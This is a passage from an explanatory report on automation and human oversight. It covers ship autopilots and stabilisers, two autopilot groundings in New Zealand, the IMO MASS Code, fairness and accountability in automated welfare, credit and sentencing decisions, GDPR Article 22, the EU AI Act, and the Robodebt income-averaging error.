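A passenger ship in rough weather uses both autonomous control and decision support. Fins below the waterline tilt every few seconds to reduce rolling, and nobody on the bridge approves the movements. Software may also recommend changing the ship's trim by pumping ballast water from the stern to the bow to save fuel, but an officer normally decides whether to do it. On a ship, trim usually means the difference in draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline) between bow and stern, not the aircraft control setting that MCAS changed by itself.

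### Hydrofoils, fins and interceptors

A hydrofoil is a boat with wings, called foils, under its hull. At speed the foils lift the hull clear of the water, which greatly reduces drag. Some hydrofoils have V-shaped foils that break the surface. If such a boat sinks a little, more of each foil goes under water and produces lift, so the boat rises again without a controller. Fully submerged foils give a smoother ride, but their lift hardly changes with depth. Their shape doesn't bring the boat back to the right height or stop it from tipping over, so a computer has to do both.

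Boeing's Jetfoil, a passenger ferry from the 1970s, works this way. The captain chooses a flying height, which is the setpoint. Sensors at the bow measure the distance to the water, while gyroscopes and accelerometers measure how the boat is tilting and moving. If the boat is too low, the controller lowers flaps on the foils, which increases their lift. As new sensor readings show the boat rising, the controller eases the flaps back.

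The control loop has to be fast. At 45 knots, a boat heading into waves 50 metres long meets a new one about every 1.6 seconds, and the controller needs to make many corrections during each wave. A helmsman with a half-second lag would make each correction almost a third of a wave late.

The controller can hold the boat level in small waves, but in large ones it has to make the boat rise and fall with the surface, or the hull will hit the crests and the foils may come out of the water in the troughs. Engineers set the balance between the two in advance by choosing how strongly the controller responds to each sensor. If the system fails, the boat can come down on its hull and float. A sudden drop could injure passengers, but this is a far safer fallback than the X-29 had.

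A large ship may take 10 to 20 seconds to roll to one side, then the other, and back, so a person could probably keep up for a few minutes. The better reasons to automate roll control are that the ship needs the same simple correction thousands of times a day, sensors can measure the roll accurately, and one wrong fin movement does little harm.

Stabiliser fins stick out from the sides of the hull like short wings. A gyroscope measures how fast the ship is rolling, and the controller tilts the fins so that the passing water pushes against the movement. This matters most when waves arrive at the ship's natural rolling rhythm, because each one then adds to the roll, like a series of pushes on a swing. The roll builds up to an angle of roughly

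*φ = φ₀ / (2ζ)*

where *φ₀* is the angle at which the ship would lean if the same force were constant, and *ζ* is the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly rolling dies away by itself. As an invented example, take a force that would lean the ship by 2 degrees. With a damping ratio of 0.05, the ship rolls to 20 degrees. If the fins raise the ratio to 0.25, it rolls to only 4. Like an aircraft's control surfaces, fins lose force quickly as speed drops, and ordinary ones do almost nothing for a ship at anchor.

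Fast ferries and motorboats often have trim tabs, which are hinged plates at the stern, or interceptors, which are blades that slide a few centimetres down into the flow. Both raise the pressure under the stern, which lifts it and lowers the bow. A skipper can set them by hand to trim the boat for its speed and load. The same devices can also stabilise the boat by reducing pitching and rolling, but this needs a computer to move them rapidly, and differently on each side.

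### Trim as a loading decision

The crew of a cargo ship changes the ship's trim by moving weight. The change in centimetres is *w × d / M*, where *w* is the weight moved, *d* is the distance it moves along the ship and *M* is the moment needed to change the trim by one centimetre. If *M* is 1,000 tonne-metres, pumping 500 tonnes of ballast water 100 metres forward changes the trim by 50 centimetres. A pump that moves 1,000 tonnes an hour takes half an hour to do this.

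Half a metre of trim can noticeably affect fuel use because it changes the shape of the hull below the water. Many ships have a bulbous bow, a rounded nose below the waterline that reduces the bow wave at the draught and speed it was built for. If it sits too high, it may increase the wave. A stern that sits too deep can drag water behind it. The best trim therefore changes with speed and cargo, and an officer can't easily judge it by eye.

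Trim-optimisation software usually relies on calculations made before the voyage. Naval architects tow a model of the ship through a tank, or simulate water flow around the hull, at many combinations of speed, draught and trim. The results give a table of the engine power each combination needs. On board, the officer enters the speed and draught, and the software finds the trim that needs the least power. Other programs estimate the table from the ship's records of fuel, speed and weather.

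Suppose the table for 14 knots gives 8,000 kilowatts when the ship is level and 7,800 when the bow is half a metre deeper than the stern. The software recommends lowering the bow, which would save 2.5 percent. A ship that burns 30 tonnes of fuel a day would save 0.75 tonnes.

Claims of savings of a few percent are common, but many come from companies that sell the software. Savings also look larger when the comparison is with a ship kept level than with one trimmed by an experienced officer. Such small savings are hard to measure in independent trials at sea, because the power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. An error of 1 percent in the speed, or 0.14 knots at 14 knots, looks like a 3 percent change in power, which is more than the saving in the example. Even a weak current can cause an error that large. A convincing trial would need repeated runs in opposite directions,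 or data from many voyages, and its result might not apply to a ship with a different hull.

An officer also has to consider more than fuel. Heavy tanks at the bow and stern of a lightly loaded ship can bend the hull too far upwards in the middle. Water sloshing in a half-empty tank makes the ship less stable. A ship whose stern is a metre deeper than its bow needs about half a metre more water than a level ship of the same weight, and the next port may be too shallow. Raising the bow hides more of the sea from the bridge. Cargo has to come off in the right order, so the crew can't position it for trim alone.

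Software can calculate most of these limits, and loading computers already check strength and stability. But the software may not have data showing that a tank valve is sticking or that the next port has changed, and there is plenty of time to ask someone who knows. In the example, an officer who takes ten minutes to consider the recommendation wastes about five kilograms of fuel, while a mistake could damage the hull, so in the earlier comparison *W* is tiny and *C* may be very large.

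### How an autopilot steers

Steering falls between these two cases. A ship responds to its rudder over tens of seconds, which is slow enough for a person, and helmsmen steered by compass long before machines did. In *Directional Stability of Automatically Steered Bodies* (1922), the Russian-born engineer Nicolas Minorsky analysed how to do it automatically. He recognised that a good helmsman responds to more than how far the ship is off course at that moment. The resulting control law has three terms:

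*rudder angle = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of the error*

The first, or proportional, term is the correction introduced earlier, with *P* as the gain. If *P* is 1 and the bow points 10 degrees to the left of the chosen heading, the controller applies 10 degrees of right rudder. But a heavy ship keeps turning after the rudder returns to the middle, so with this term alone it would swing past the chosen heading.

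The derivative term corrects for this by responding to how fast the error is changing. Suppose *D* is 10 seconds, and the bow is now 4 degrees off and swinging back at half a degree a second. The proportional term gives 4 degrees of right rudder and the derivative term gives 5 degrees of left rudder, so the controller applies 1 degree of left rudder. This starts to slow the turn before the ship reaches its heading, as an experienced helmsman would.

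The integral term corrects for steady forces. If a side wind keeps pushing the bow round, the ship might need 3 degrees of rudder to go straight. The proportional term produces 3 degrees only when the ship is 3 degrees off course, so with that term alone the ship would stay off course. The integral term grows as long as any error remains, until it supplies the 3 degrees by itself and the error disappears.

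In trials on the battleship *New Mexico* in 1923, a controller without the derivative term kept the heading within about two degrees either way. Adding the term reduced this to about a sixth of a degree, better than most helmsmen could manage. The US Navy still did not adopt the system, partly because crews opposed it. Engineers now use three-term controllers, usually called PID controllers, throughout industry.

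A modern autopilot can hold a heading or follow a route. To hold a heading, it keeps the bow pointing in the compass direction the officer chooses, even if a current carries the ship sideways. To follow a route, it adds an outer control loop that measures how far the ship is from the route on the electronic chart and continually adjusts the heading that the inner loop holds. Many autopilots also change their gains with the ship's speed, and ignore small swings in rough seas to reduce wear on the steering gear.

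In heading mode, the controller uses no information about what lies ahead. If the setpoint is 340 degrees and a reef lies in that direction, the controller will hold that heading and steer the ship onto the reef. The officer on watch has to notice the danger and take over, and usually has minutes to do so.

### Two groundings under autopilot

On 5 October 2024 HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy ship, hit a reef off Samoa while surveying uncharted water, and it sank the next day. ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship* reports that all 75 people on board got off safely. The ship steered with two azimuth thrusters, propeller units under the stern that rotate to push in any direction. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed what happened from the ship's voyage recorder, inferring the control mode from how the thrusters moved.

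| Time | What the crew did | What the ship did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | Put the ship in autopilot | Held a heading of 340 degrees, towards the reef |
| 18:14:47 | Ordered a turn to the right | Stayed on 340 degrees |
| 18:16:43 | Ordered both thrusters astern and raised the power to 80 percent | Kept thrusting ahead |
| 18:17:00 | Raised the power to 100 percent | Continued to speed up |
| 18:17:59 | Was still trying to stop or turn the ship | Hit the reef at about 10.7 knots |
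| 18:27:40 | Switched off the autopilot | Responded normally to the thruster controls |

The crew's attempt to stop the ship made the crash worse. The recorder data suggest that the autopilot still controlled the thrusters' direction while the officer controlled their power. His order for full power astern therefore produced full power ahead, and the ship accelerated from about 6 knots. He reported that the ship was on full astern and not stopping.

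RNZ's *Manawanui sinking report released* (2024) quotes the head of the navy as saying that the crew did not realise the ship was still in autopilot and blamed a thruster fault. The Court found no evidence of a steering or control failure. It also found that the first step in the drill for a failed thruster is to take the ship out of autopilot, so the crew could have regained control by following that drill, even though their diagnosis was wrong. The ship hit the reef a little over three minutes after the first failed turn, but the crew took nearly 13 minutes to switch off the autopilot.

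The way the crew was working made the mistake easier to make. The ship was sailing back and forth across the survey area, and in the nine minutes before the last leg the crew switched between manual steering and autopilot several times. The officer steering had not completed the required training on the thrusters, and neither his supervisor nor the captain had the navy's endorsement for that ship. The Court names a series of human errors as the direct cause and lists twelve contributing factors, including haste, poor supervision and weak risk management.

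It might also have helped to have an alarm that sounded whenever the thrusters pointed somewhere other than where the officer had ordered, or an autopilot that disconnected after a large movement of the controls. With the second change, though, someone who knocked a control by accident might switch off the autopilot without noticing.

The ferry *Aratere* had run aground near Picton, New Zealand, on 21 June 2024, also under autopilot. According to the interim report by the country's Transport Accident Investigation Commission, the autopilot was following a programmed route when someone on the bridge triggered the next turn too early, and the ferry turned towards the shore. The crew noticed but could not switch to manual steering in time. They put the engines astern, but the bow still ran aground.

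The ferry had received a new steering control system the month before. To take over from the autopilot, the crew had to match the steering settings on two consoles or hold down a button for five seconds. They did not know this, and expected to regain control in the usual way.

The *Manawanui*'s officers did not know the autopilot was on, while the *Aratere*'s officers knew but could not turn it off. Both crews were on the loop as defined earlier, because they had the authority to step in and the controls within reach. Anyone who assessed safety on those facts alone would have concluded that each ship had adequate human oversight.

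### Rules for autonomous merchant ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for "maritime autonomous surface ships". It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. IMO plans to gather experience with it, adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 and bring that into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), the Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, so it would not have covered the *Manawanui*, a naval vessel, or the *Aratere*, a passenger ferry.

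The text of the Code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) says that every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, whatever the mode of operation. The master may work from a remote operations centre on shore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be in charge at a time. Remote operators should meet at least the international qualification standards for seafarers and have extra training in remote operation.

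The Code defines a control action by the same four stages as Parasuraman and colleagues, and it treats a ship's functions differently:

- An autonomous navigation system may draw up a voyage plan, but it should not use or change one until the master has checked and approved it.
- The system may steer and avoid collisions by itself, and people should be able to override it immediately, using simple controls that are independent of it.
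- A stability system should monitor the ship continuously, raise alerts and be able to suggest remedies, such as a change of speed or course.

In this report's terms, the master is in the loop for the voyage plan and on the loop for steering, while the stability system provides decision support. A ship with a crew divides the work in much the same way. A voyage plan can wait for the master's approval, but steering sometimes can't because a collision may be minutes away.

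Some of the Code's provisions address the kind of confusion that occurred in the two groundings. Remote operators should know which systems they can control and which place currently has control. Only one place should have control at a time, and a handover should never leave the ship without control. Operators also need "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before they take over. The Code leaves the details to each ship's concept of operations, a document that the ship's government reviews, so the protection depends heavily on how strictly governments apply the Code.

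Adding a veto or approval button may be easier than giving operators the information they need to use it. Mansor's *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer* describes tests of a Rolls-Royce system that manages a ship's engines and generators. On a simulated destroyer, the system could act alone, act unless a person vetoed its decision within a set time, or wait for approval. People with naval experience found the display clear and mostly sufficient when the system acted alone. When they had to veto or approve its decisions, they found that the same display gave too little information and was hard to interpret quickly. The designers had done little more than add the buttons. The tests involved too few people for firm statistics, but the finding is plausible, because judging a decision takes more information than following what a machine is doing.

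The Code also says that operators should always be able and prepared to take over an autonomous function without putting the task at risk. A remote operator can't do this when the radio link fails, or perhaps when two ships need help at once. For a failed link, the Code requires a fallback state, a safe condition that the ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. It should be possible to drop the anchor automatically or remotely in this state, though that only helps in shallow water. For simultaneous calls for help, the Code says a government may need to review its approval of a control centre when the centre takes on another ship, even if that is only its second.

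## Why decisions about benefits, credit and punishment are given to people

Software that decides welfare claims, loans or prison sentences needs a target and a way to measure it, just as a ship's autopilot needs a heading chosen by an officer and a compass. Many researchers doubt that such software can have either, because people disagree about what a fair result would be, they change their behaviour in response to the rule, and the data leave out facts that matter. A separate argument is that anyone who loses a benefit or goes to prison has a right to reasons, an appeal and an official who answers for the decision. These arguments support different roles for people, and only some of those roles involve deciding each case.

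### No agreed setpoint

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, divided problems into "tame" ones, such as solving an equation, and "wicked" ones, such as reducing poverty or crime. A tame problem has a clear statement and a test for whether it is solved. How people state a wicked problem largely determines the remedy. If poverty is a lack of income, a government might raise benefits, but if it comes from bad schools or poor health, higher benefits would treat only a symptom. Answers to wicked problems can be better or worse but not true or false, and each attempt changes people's lives, so a planner can't experiment freely. Rittel and Webber also held that "there is no objective definition of equity".

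*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) describes three principles that negotiators use for a fair outcome: each party receives a share in proportion to what it put in, an equal share, or a share in proportion to its need. Welfare systems use all three. Unemployment insurance that pays more to people who earned more follows the first, a flat payment for every child follows the second, and means-tested housing support follows the third. A computer can apply any of these principles, but no calculation shows which one a government should adopt.

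People who agree to treat two groups equally may find that equal treatment can be defined in incompatible ways. In an invented example, a bank gives each of 2,000 loan applicants a high or a low score. In both groups, applicants with a high score have a 90 percent chance of repaying, and those with a low score have a 40 percent chance. The bank lends to everyone with a high score and nobody else.

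| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, would repay | 720 | 180 |
| High score, would default | 80 | 20 |
| Low score, would repay | 80 | 320 |
| Low score, would default | 120 | 480 |
| Reliable borrowers who get a loan | 720 of 800 (90%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |

The bank can say that it treats people the same if they are equally likely to repay. A reliable borrower in group B can reply that she has a 36 percent chance of getting a loan, while a reliable borrower in group A has a 90 percent chance.

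The bank can't satisfy both without ignoring the score. Suppose it lends to a share *p* of high scorers and a share *q* of low scorers, using the same shares in both groups. Reliable borrowers then get loans at a rate of *0.9p + 0.1q* in group A and *0.36p + 0.64q* in group B. These rates are equal only if *p = q*, so a high score would give no advantage.

The bank could instead use different rules for the two groups. If it also lent to 675 of group B's low scorers, 90 percent of that group's reliable borrowers would get loans, but 425 of its 875 borrowers would default, which would harm both them and the bank. If it turned away 480 of group A's high scorers, the share of that group's reliable borrowers who get loans would fall to 36 percent, and nobody in group B would benefit.

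Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general version of this conflict in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose two groups repay loans at different rates and nobody can predict repayment perfectly. If a given score means the same chance of repayment in both groups, the groups' average scores can't match both among borrowers who repay and among those who default.

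The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use when deciding bail and sentences. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica studied defendants in one Florida county. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true, because the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among the black defendants.

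Replacing the score with a loan officer or a judge would not remove the conflict between measures of fairness, because it affects anyone who can't predict perfectly. It might only hide the conflict, since a hundred loan officers could each balance the measures differently without recording how. With software, somebody at least has to choose a balance. Jonker and colleagues suggest that software could also calculate several measures of fairness and leave people to judge between them.

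The argument therefore shows that people should choose the standard, preferably people who have to defend it in public, but not that a person should apply it every time. Once a parliament has set an income limit for a benefit, comparing a claimant's income with the limit is a tame problem. But some laws leave the difficult choice to be made in each case, as when an official must decide whether repaying a debt would cause "undue hardship". Sentencing is similar, because a judge may have to weigh deterrence against the prisoner's chance of reform. In such cases, the argument does support a human decision.

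### When people respond to the rule

A rock stays where it is when a rover predicts that it will be in the way. A prediction about people can change what they do, and Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this effect *Performative Prediction* in a 2020 paper of that name. For example, a bank that expects a group of customers to default may charge them more interest, which makes their loans harder to repay. In the simplest case,

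*y = a + εx*

where *x* is the default rate that the bank predicts and *y* is the rate that follows. The rate would be *a* if the bank charged nothing extra for risk, and *ε* is the number of points that each point of predicted default adds.

Suppose *a* is 10 percent and *ε* is 0.5. If the bank predicts that 10 percent of the group will default, 15 percent do. If it then updates its model to predict 15 percent, 17.5 percent default. With repeated updates, the predictions settle at *a / (1 − ε)*, or 20 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. The bank's predictions now match its records, so testing their accuracy would not show that its prices cause half the defaults. If *ε* were 1 or more, the predicted rate would keep rising.

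Acting on a prediction can make it wrong. If a school predicts that a pupil will fail and gives her extra lessons, she may pass. Applicants who learn how a credit score works may also improve it without becoming more likely to repay, perhaps by opening a type of account that raises the score.

But human decisions have these effects too. If loan officers expected a group to default and charged it more, they would produce the same 20 percent, and none of them could discover this from a single file. The bank could discover it by offering lower rates to a random sample of customers. Performative prediction is therefore more a reason to test the results of a policy, whoever applies it, than to have a person decide each loan.

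Using many human decision-makers gives some protection. Applicants can't all learn the same trick if each branch has its own habits, and one manager's mistaken belief affects only one branch. If every branch uses the same model, a trick that works at one will work at all of them, and a mistake affects all the customers at once. The X-29's engineers could measure how the aircraft responded to its control surfaces and expect the same response the following week, but a bank can't expect its customers to keep responding the same way once they have worked out the rule.

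### What the data leave out

Mike Cooley, an Irish engineer and trade unionist at the British company Lucas Aerospace, argued in *Architect or Bee?* (1980) that computer-aided design was separating the planning of work from the doing of it. The title refers to Karl Marx's remark that even a bad architect, unlike a bee, pictures the building before making it. Cooley feared that companies would lose tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words. For example, a machinist may hear that a cutting tool is about to break but be unable to describe the sound well enough for someone else to program a machine to detect it.

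Howard Rosenbrock shared this concern, though he was a leading control engineer. His software for designing control systems graphed the effects of a choice and left the decision to the engineer. In the 1980s he led a project in Manchester to develop a lathe that its operator could program on the shop floor, instead of running programs written in an office. He and Cooley wanted machines that helped people use and develop their skills. Their approach, called human-centred design, is a case for decision support as much as against automation.

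A welfare office also depends on knowledge that is hard to record. A caseworker visiting a claimant may notice that he has no food in the kitchen or doesn't understand the form he has signed. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* makes the general point that people base decisions on many contextual facts that are very difficult to turn into data and weigh. It also describes five months of fieldwork at an English local authority that wanted to prevent falls among older people.

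The authority's software searched social workers' notes for signs of risk, such as the word "fall". It then predicted whether a risk of falling would appear in a person's notes during the next nine months, which is only a proxy for whether that person would fall. Someone who rarely saw a social worker could be in serious danger and have almost nothing on file. Call-centre staff, who had no background in health or social care, telephoned people who scored above a set threshold, asked a fixed list of questions and offered help such as exercise classes.

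The project team considered two human checks. A practitioner could read the notes of everyone on the list, or staff could use a spreadsheet to remove people who had died or were living in care homes. The practitioner would probably find more errors, but because both checks start from the software's list, neither would find a person at risk whom the software had left out.

Whether a human decision-maker brings in the missing facts depends on the job. A caseworker who spends five minutes reading the same records as the software has little information to add. People also need feedback to become skilled, and caseworkers often don't get it. A judge may learn that someone she released has reoffended, but she can't learn that someone she jailed would have stayed out of trouble. A decision-maker who meets a claimant also notices his accent and appearance, which may influence the decision when they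 should not. The argument from missing facts is strongest for people who meet the claimant, have time to ask questions and find out later whether they were right.

### Reasons, appeals and responsibility

A person can object to a wrong decision about them, unlike a rover that takes a wrong turn. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. A correction made after the payments stopped might come too late for someone with no other income.

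This right does not depend on who made the original decision. A program that applies fixed rules can print the rule, the claimant's income and the resulting payment, which may explain more than a caseworker's letter. People also give reasons that are not their real ones. An agency could let software make routine decisions and have a trained official hear any appeal.

But an appeal is a weak safeguard if few people use it. Claimants may not know that they can appeal, or may assume that the computer is right. The official who hears the appeal also needs to know how the software reached its result. Appeals work best when the agency explains the decision in plain language and keeps paying the benefit until someone has reviewed the decision. If the agency cannot do this, the case for having a person make the original decision is much stronger.

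Somebody also has to answer for mistakes. A minister or agency head can be responsible for software, as a ship's master is for an autopilot. Naming a caseworker on the decision letter adds little accountability if she had no way to check the result.

Letting a machine decide punishments raises a further objection. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that punishment expresses condemnation, while a mere penalty does not. If a prison sentence is a community's judgement of a person, it seems reasonable to require a member of that community to pass it, even if a machine would choose the same number of years. Speed-camera fines carry little condemnation, which may be why drivers complain more about the cameras' accuracy than about the absence of a judge. American courts have compromised over risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's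 Supreme Court let judges consider a COMPAS score even though its maker kept the method secret, but ruled that the score must not determine the sentence.

### The case for letting the machine decide

Human officials can be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, compared asylum decisions in American immigration courts. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. Differences between the cases can hardly explain such a gap.

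Officials and lenders also discriminate. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues found in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022) that Black and Latino borrowers in the United States paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. Online lenders that relied on algorithms had smaller gaps on some types of loan and similar gaps on others. Automation can therefore reduce discrimination or repeat it. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes Amazon's experimental recruiting software, which scored applicants from one to five and marked women down because it had learned from records of a mostly male industry.

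Speed and cost matter to claimants as well as to governments. If a caseworker spent 20 minutes on each of a million simple renewals, an agency would need about 200 full-time staff for work that software could do overnight. Those staff could instead visit people with complicated claims. Software can also help people who would never apply. Since 2019 Estonia has used its population register to offer family benefits to new parents, who only have to confirm the offer.

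Many entitlements also follow from fixed rules. If a family receives the same payment for every child under 16, officials only need to check each child's age, and any variation between their decisions is an error. People already accept traffic lights, which control who must wait without a police officer considering each driver's reasons. Natarajan and colleagues similarly recommend automating the grading of assignments, while the teacher sets the grading policy and reviews uncertain cases.

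An agency can also treat favourable and unfavourable decisions differently. It might let software approve claims but leave refusals to a person, because a wrong refusal usually harms the claimant more than a wrong approval. This would save much of the work, and people who lost an income could still argue their case to a person. A wrong approval can still harm the claimant, because the agency may demand the money back if it later discovers the mistake.

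### European data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the Regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

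There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision.

An obvious way around Article 22 is to call the machine's output advice. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether people will repay. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made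 the actual decisions.

The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not get a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The Court also held that the Article is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person has not complained.

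In terms of the four stages, SCHUFA analysed information and left the choice of action to the bank, but the Court looked at what the bank did with the score. This seems right, because the bank's formal power to disagree with the score did little for applicants if the bank almost never used it. However, the ruling does not specify how often a lender must depart from a score before it no longer counts as drawing strongly on it. The National Law Review reports that the Court also left it to the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated credit assessment used their data, and that a company can't refuse to give one simply by claiming a trade secret.

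The English project on falls also struggled to identify which step was the decision. Team members often reminded one another that the software did not choose anyone's care, because a person did that by telephone. A colleague who worked on privacy thought that passing the predictions to the call centre might itself be a decision. Choosing who was eligible for the programme, an even earlier step, was another possible decision. A human check at the last step can't restore a service to someone who was excluded earlier.

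*Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* quotes 2017 guidance in which European regulators say human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The three grounds would remain, but wording the article as a permission would probably make it easier for companies to defend automation. SPCR (2026), the Czech industry confederation, welcomed the proposal and argued that legal uncertainty was holding back compliance and innovation. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) a draft by member governments that appeared to remove the rewrite. Agence Europe reports in *Cyprus presidency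 of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* that a revised draft restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions.

The governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law). The original Article 22 therefore still applies as of late 2026.

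### Discretion in Germany and safeguards in Britain

Since 2017, section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by machine, provided that a legal provision permits it and the official would have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are clear. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether the facts meet a vague condition, such as suitability for a post. A machine could therefore issue a parking permit to everyone who lives in a zone and owns a registered car, but a person would have to decide which applicants deserve an exception.

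This rule fits the argument about setpoints because it automates decisions only where lawmakers have settled the standard. It deals less well with disputed facts. A law may leave no choice about the payment due to a couple, but deciding whether two people who share a flat are a couple can take a great deal of judgement. Fixed rules also give wrong results when the figures are wrong, as happened when Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts from averaged incomes.

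Section 24 of the Act partly covers this problem. It requires an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and that the automatic process would miss. Section 31a of the separate code for social benefits allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official, and it repeats this duty. The duty protects only people who realise that the authority lacks a fact and manage to report it.

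Britain kept the EU's Article 22 after leaving the Union but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically on nearly any lawful basis for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

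Under the British approach, a person becomes involved after the decision instead of before it. This is reasonable for a refused phone contract, since the applicant can try another company while she waits, but it helps less when someone needs the money this week. The Act counts a decision as fully automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result, so quickly clicking to approve a decision should not be enough to avoid the safeguards.

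### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system's design as well as the decision. Its high-risk category includes software that assesses creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, and several uses in policing and the courts. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

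Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A benefits system could satisfy Article 14 if a person monitored it and could step in. Article 22 of the GDPR would still forbid the software from stopping payments by itself, unless one of the three exceptions applied.

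The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The Council gave final approval to the changes on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

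The standards matter because Article 14 specifies what overseers must be able to do but not how to test whether they can. A provider might supply a clear screen, a manual and a stop button, but if an office then gave each overseer 300 cases a day, she would have no time to use them. The Article sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that she must catch.

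## Three benefit systems that accused people wrongly

In the 2010s, benefit agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan used software to look for overpayments and fraud. Each agency wrongly accused at least tens of thousands of people. Officials took part in many of the wrong decisions, and some of the worst errors came from rules that would have been wrong whoever applied them. Both facts weaken the argument critics often draw from these cases, that a person should make such decisions.

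| System | Method | Output | What officials did with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Simple arithmetic | A debt | Usually nothing, if the person did not reply |
| Risk-classification model, Netherlands | Machine learning | A risk score | Reviewed the files with the highest scores |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Fixed if-then rules | A finding of fraud | Nothing in most cases, but investigators handled about a third |

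### Robodebt

Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, while their employers reported their pay to the tax office. From July 2015 to November 2019 the Department of Human Services compared the two automatically. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, sets out the steps:

1. The software took a person's employment income for the year from tax records.
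2. It divided this income evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the department asked the person for evidence that the reported figure was right.
5. If the person did not provide it, the department demanded repayment of the benefits that the average implied she should not have received.

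The second step, called income averaging, could show a debt that a person did not owe. In an invented example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. In each of the other 13 fortnights, she correctly reports no earnings and receives a $500 benefit. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
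|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings assumed after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 |

The software concludes that she received $450 too much in each of the last 13 fortnights and owes $5,850. In fact she owes nothing.

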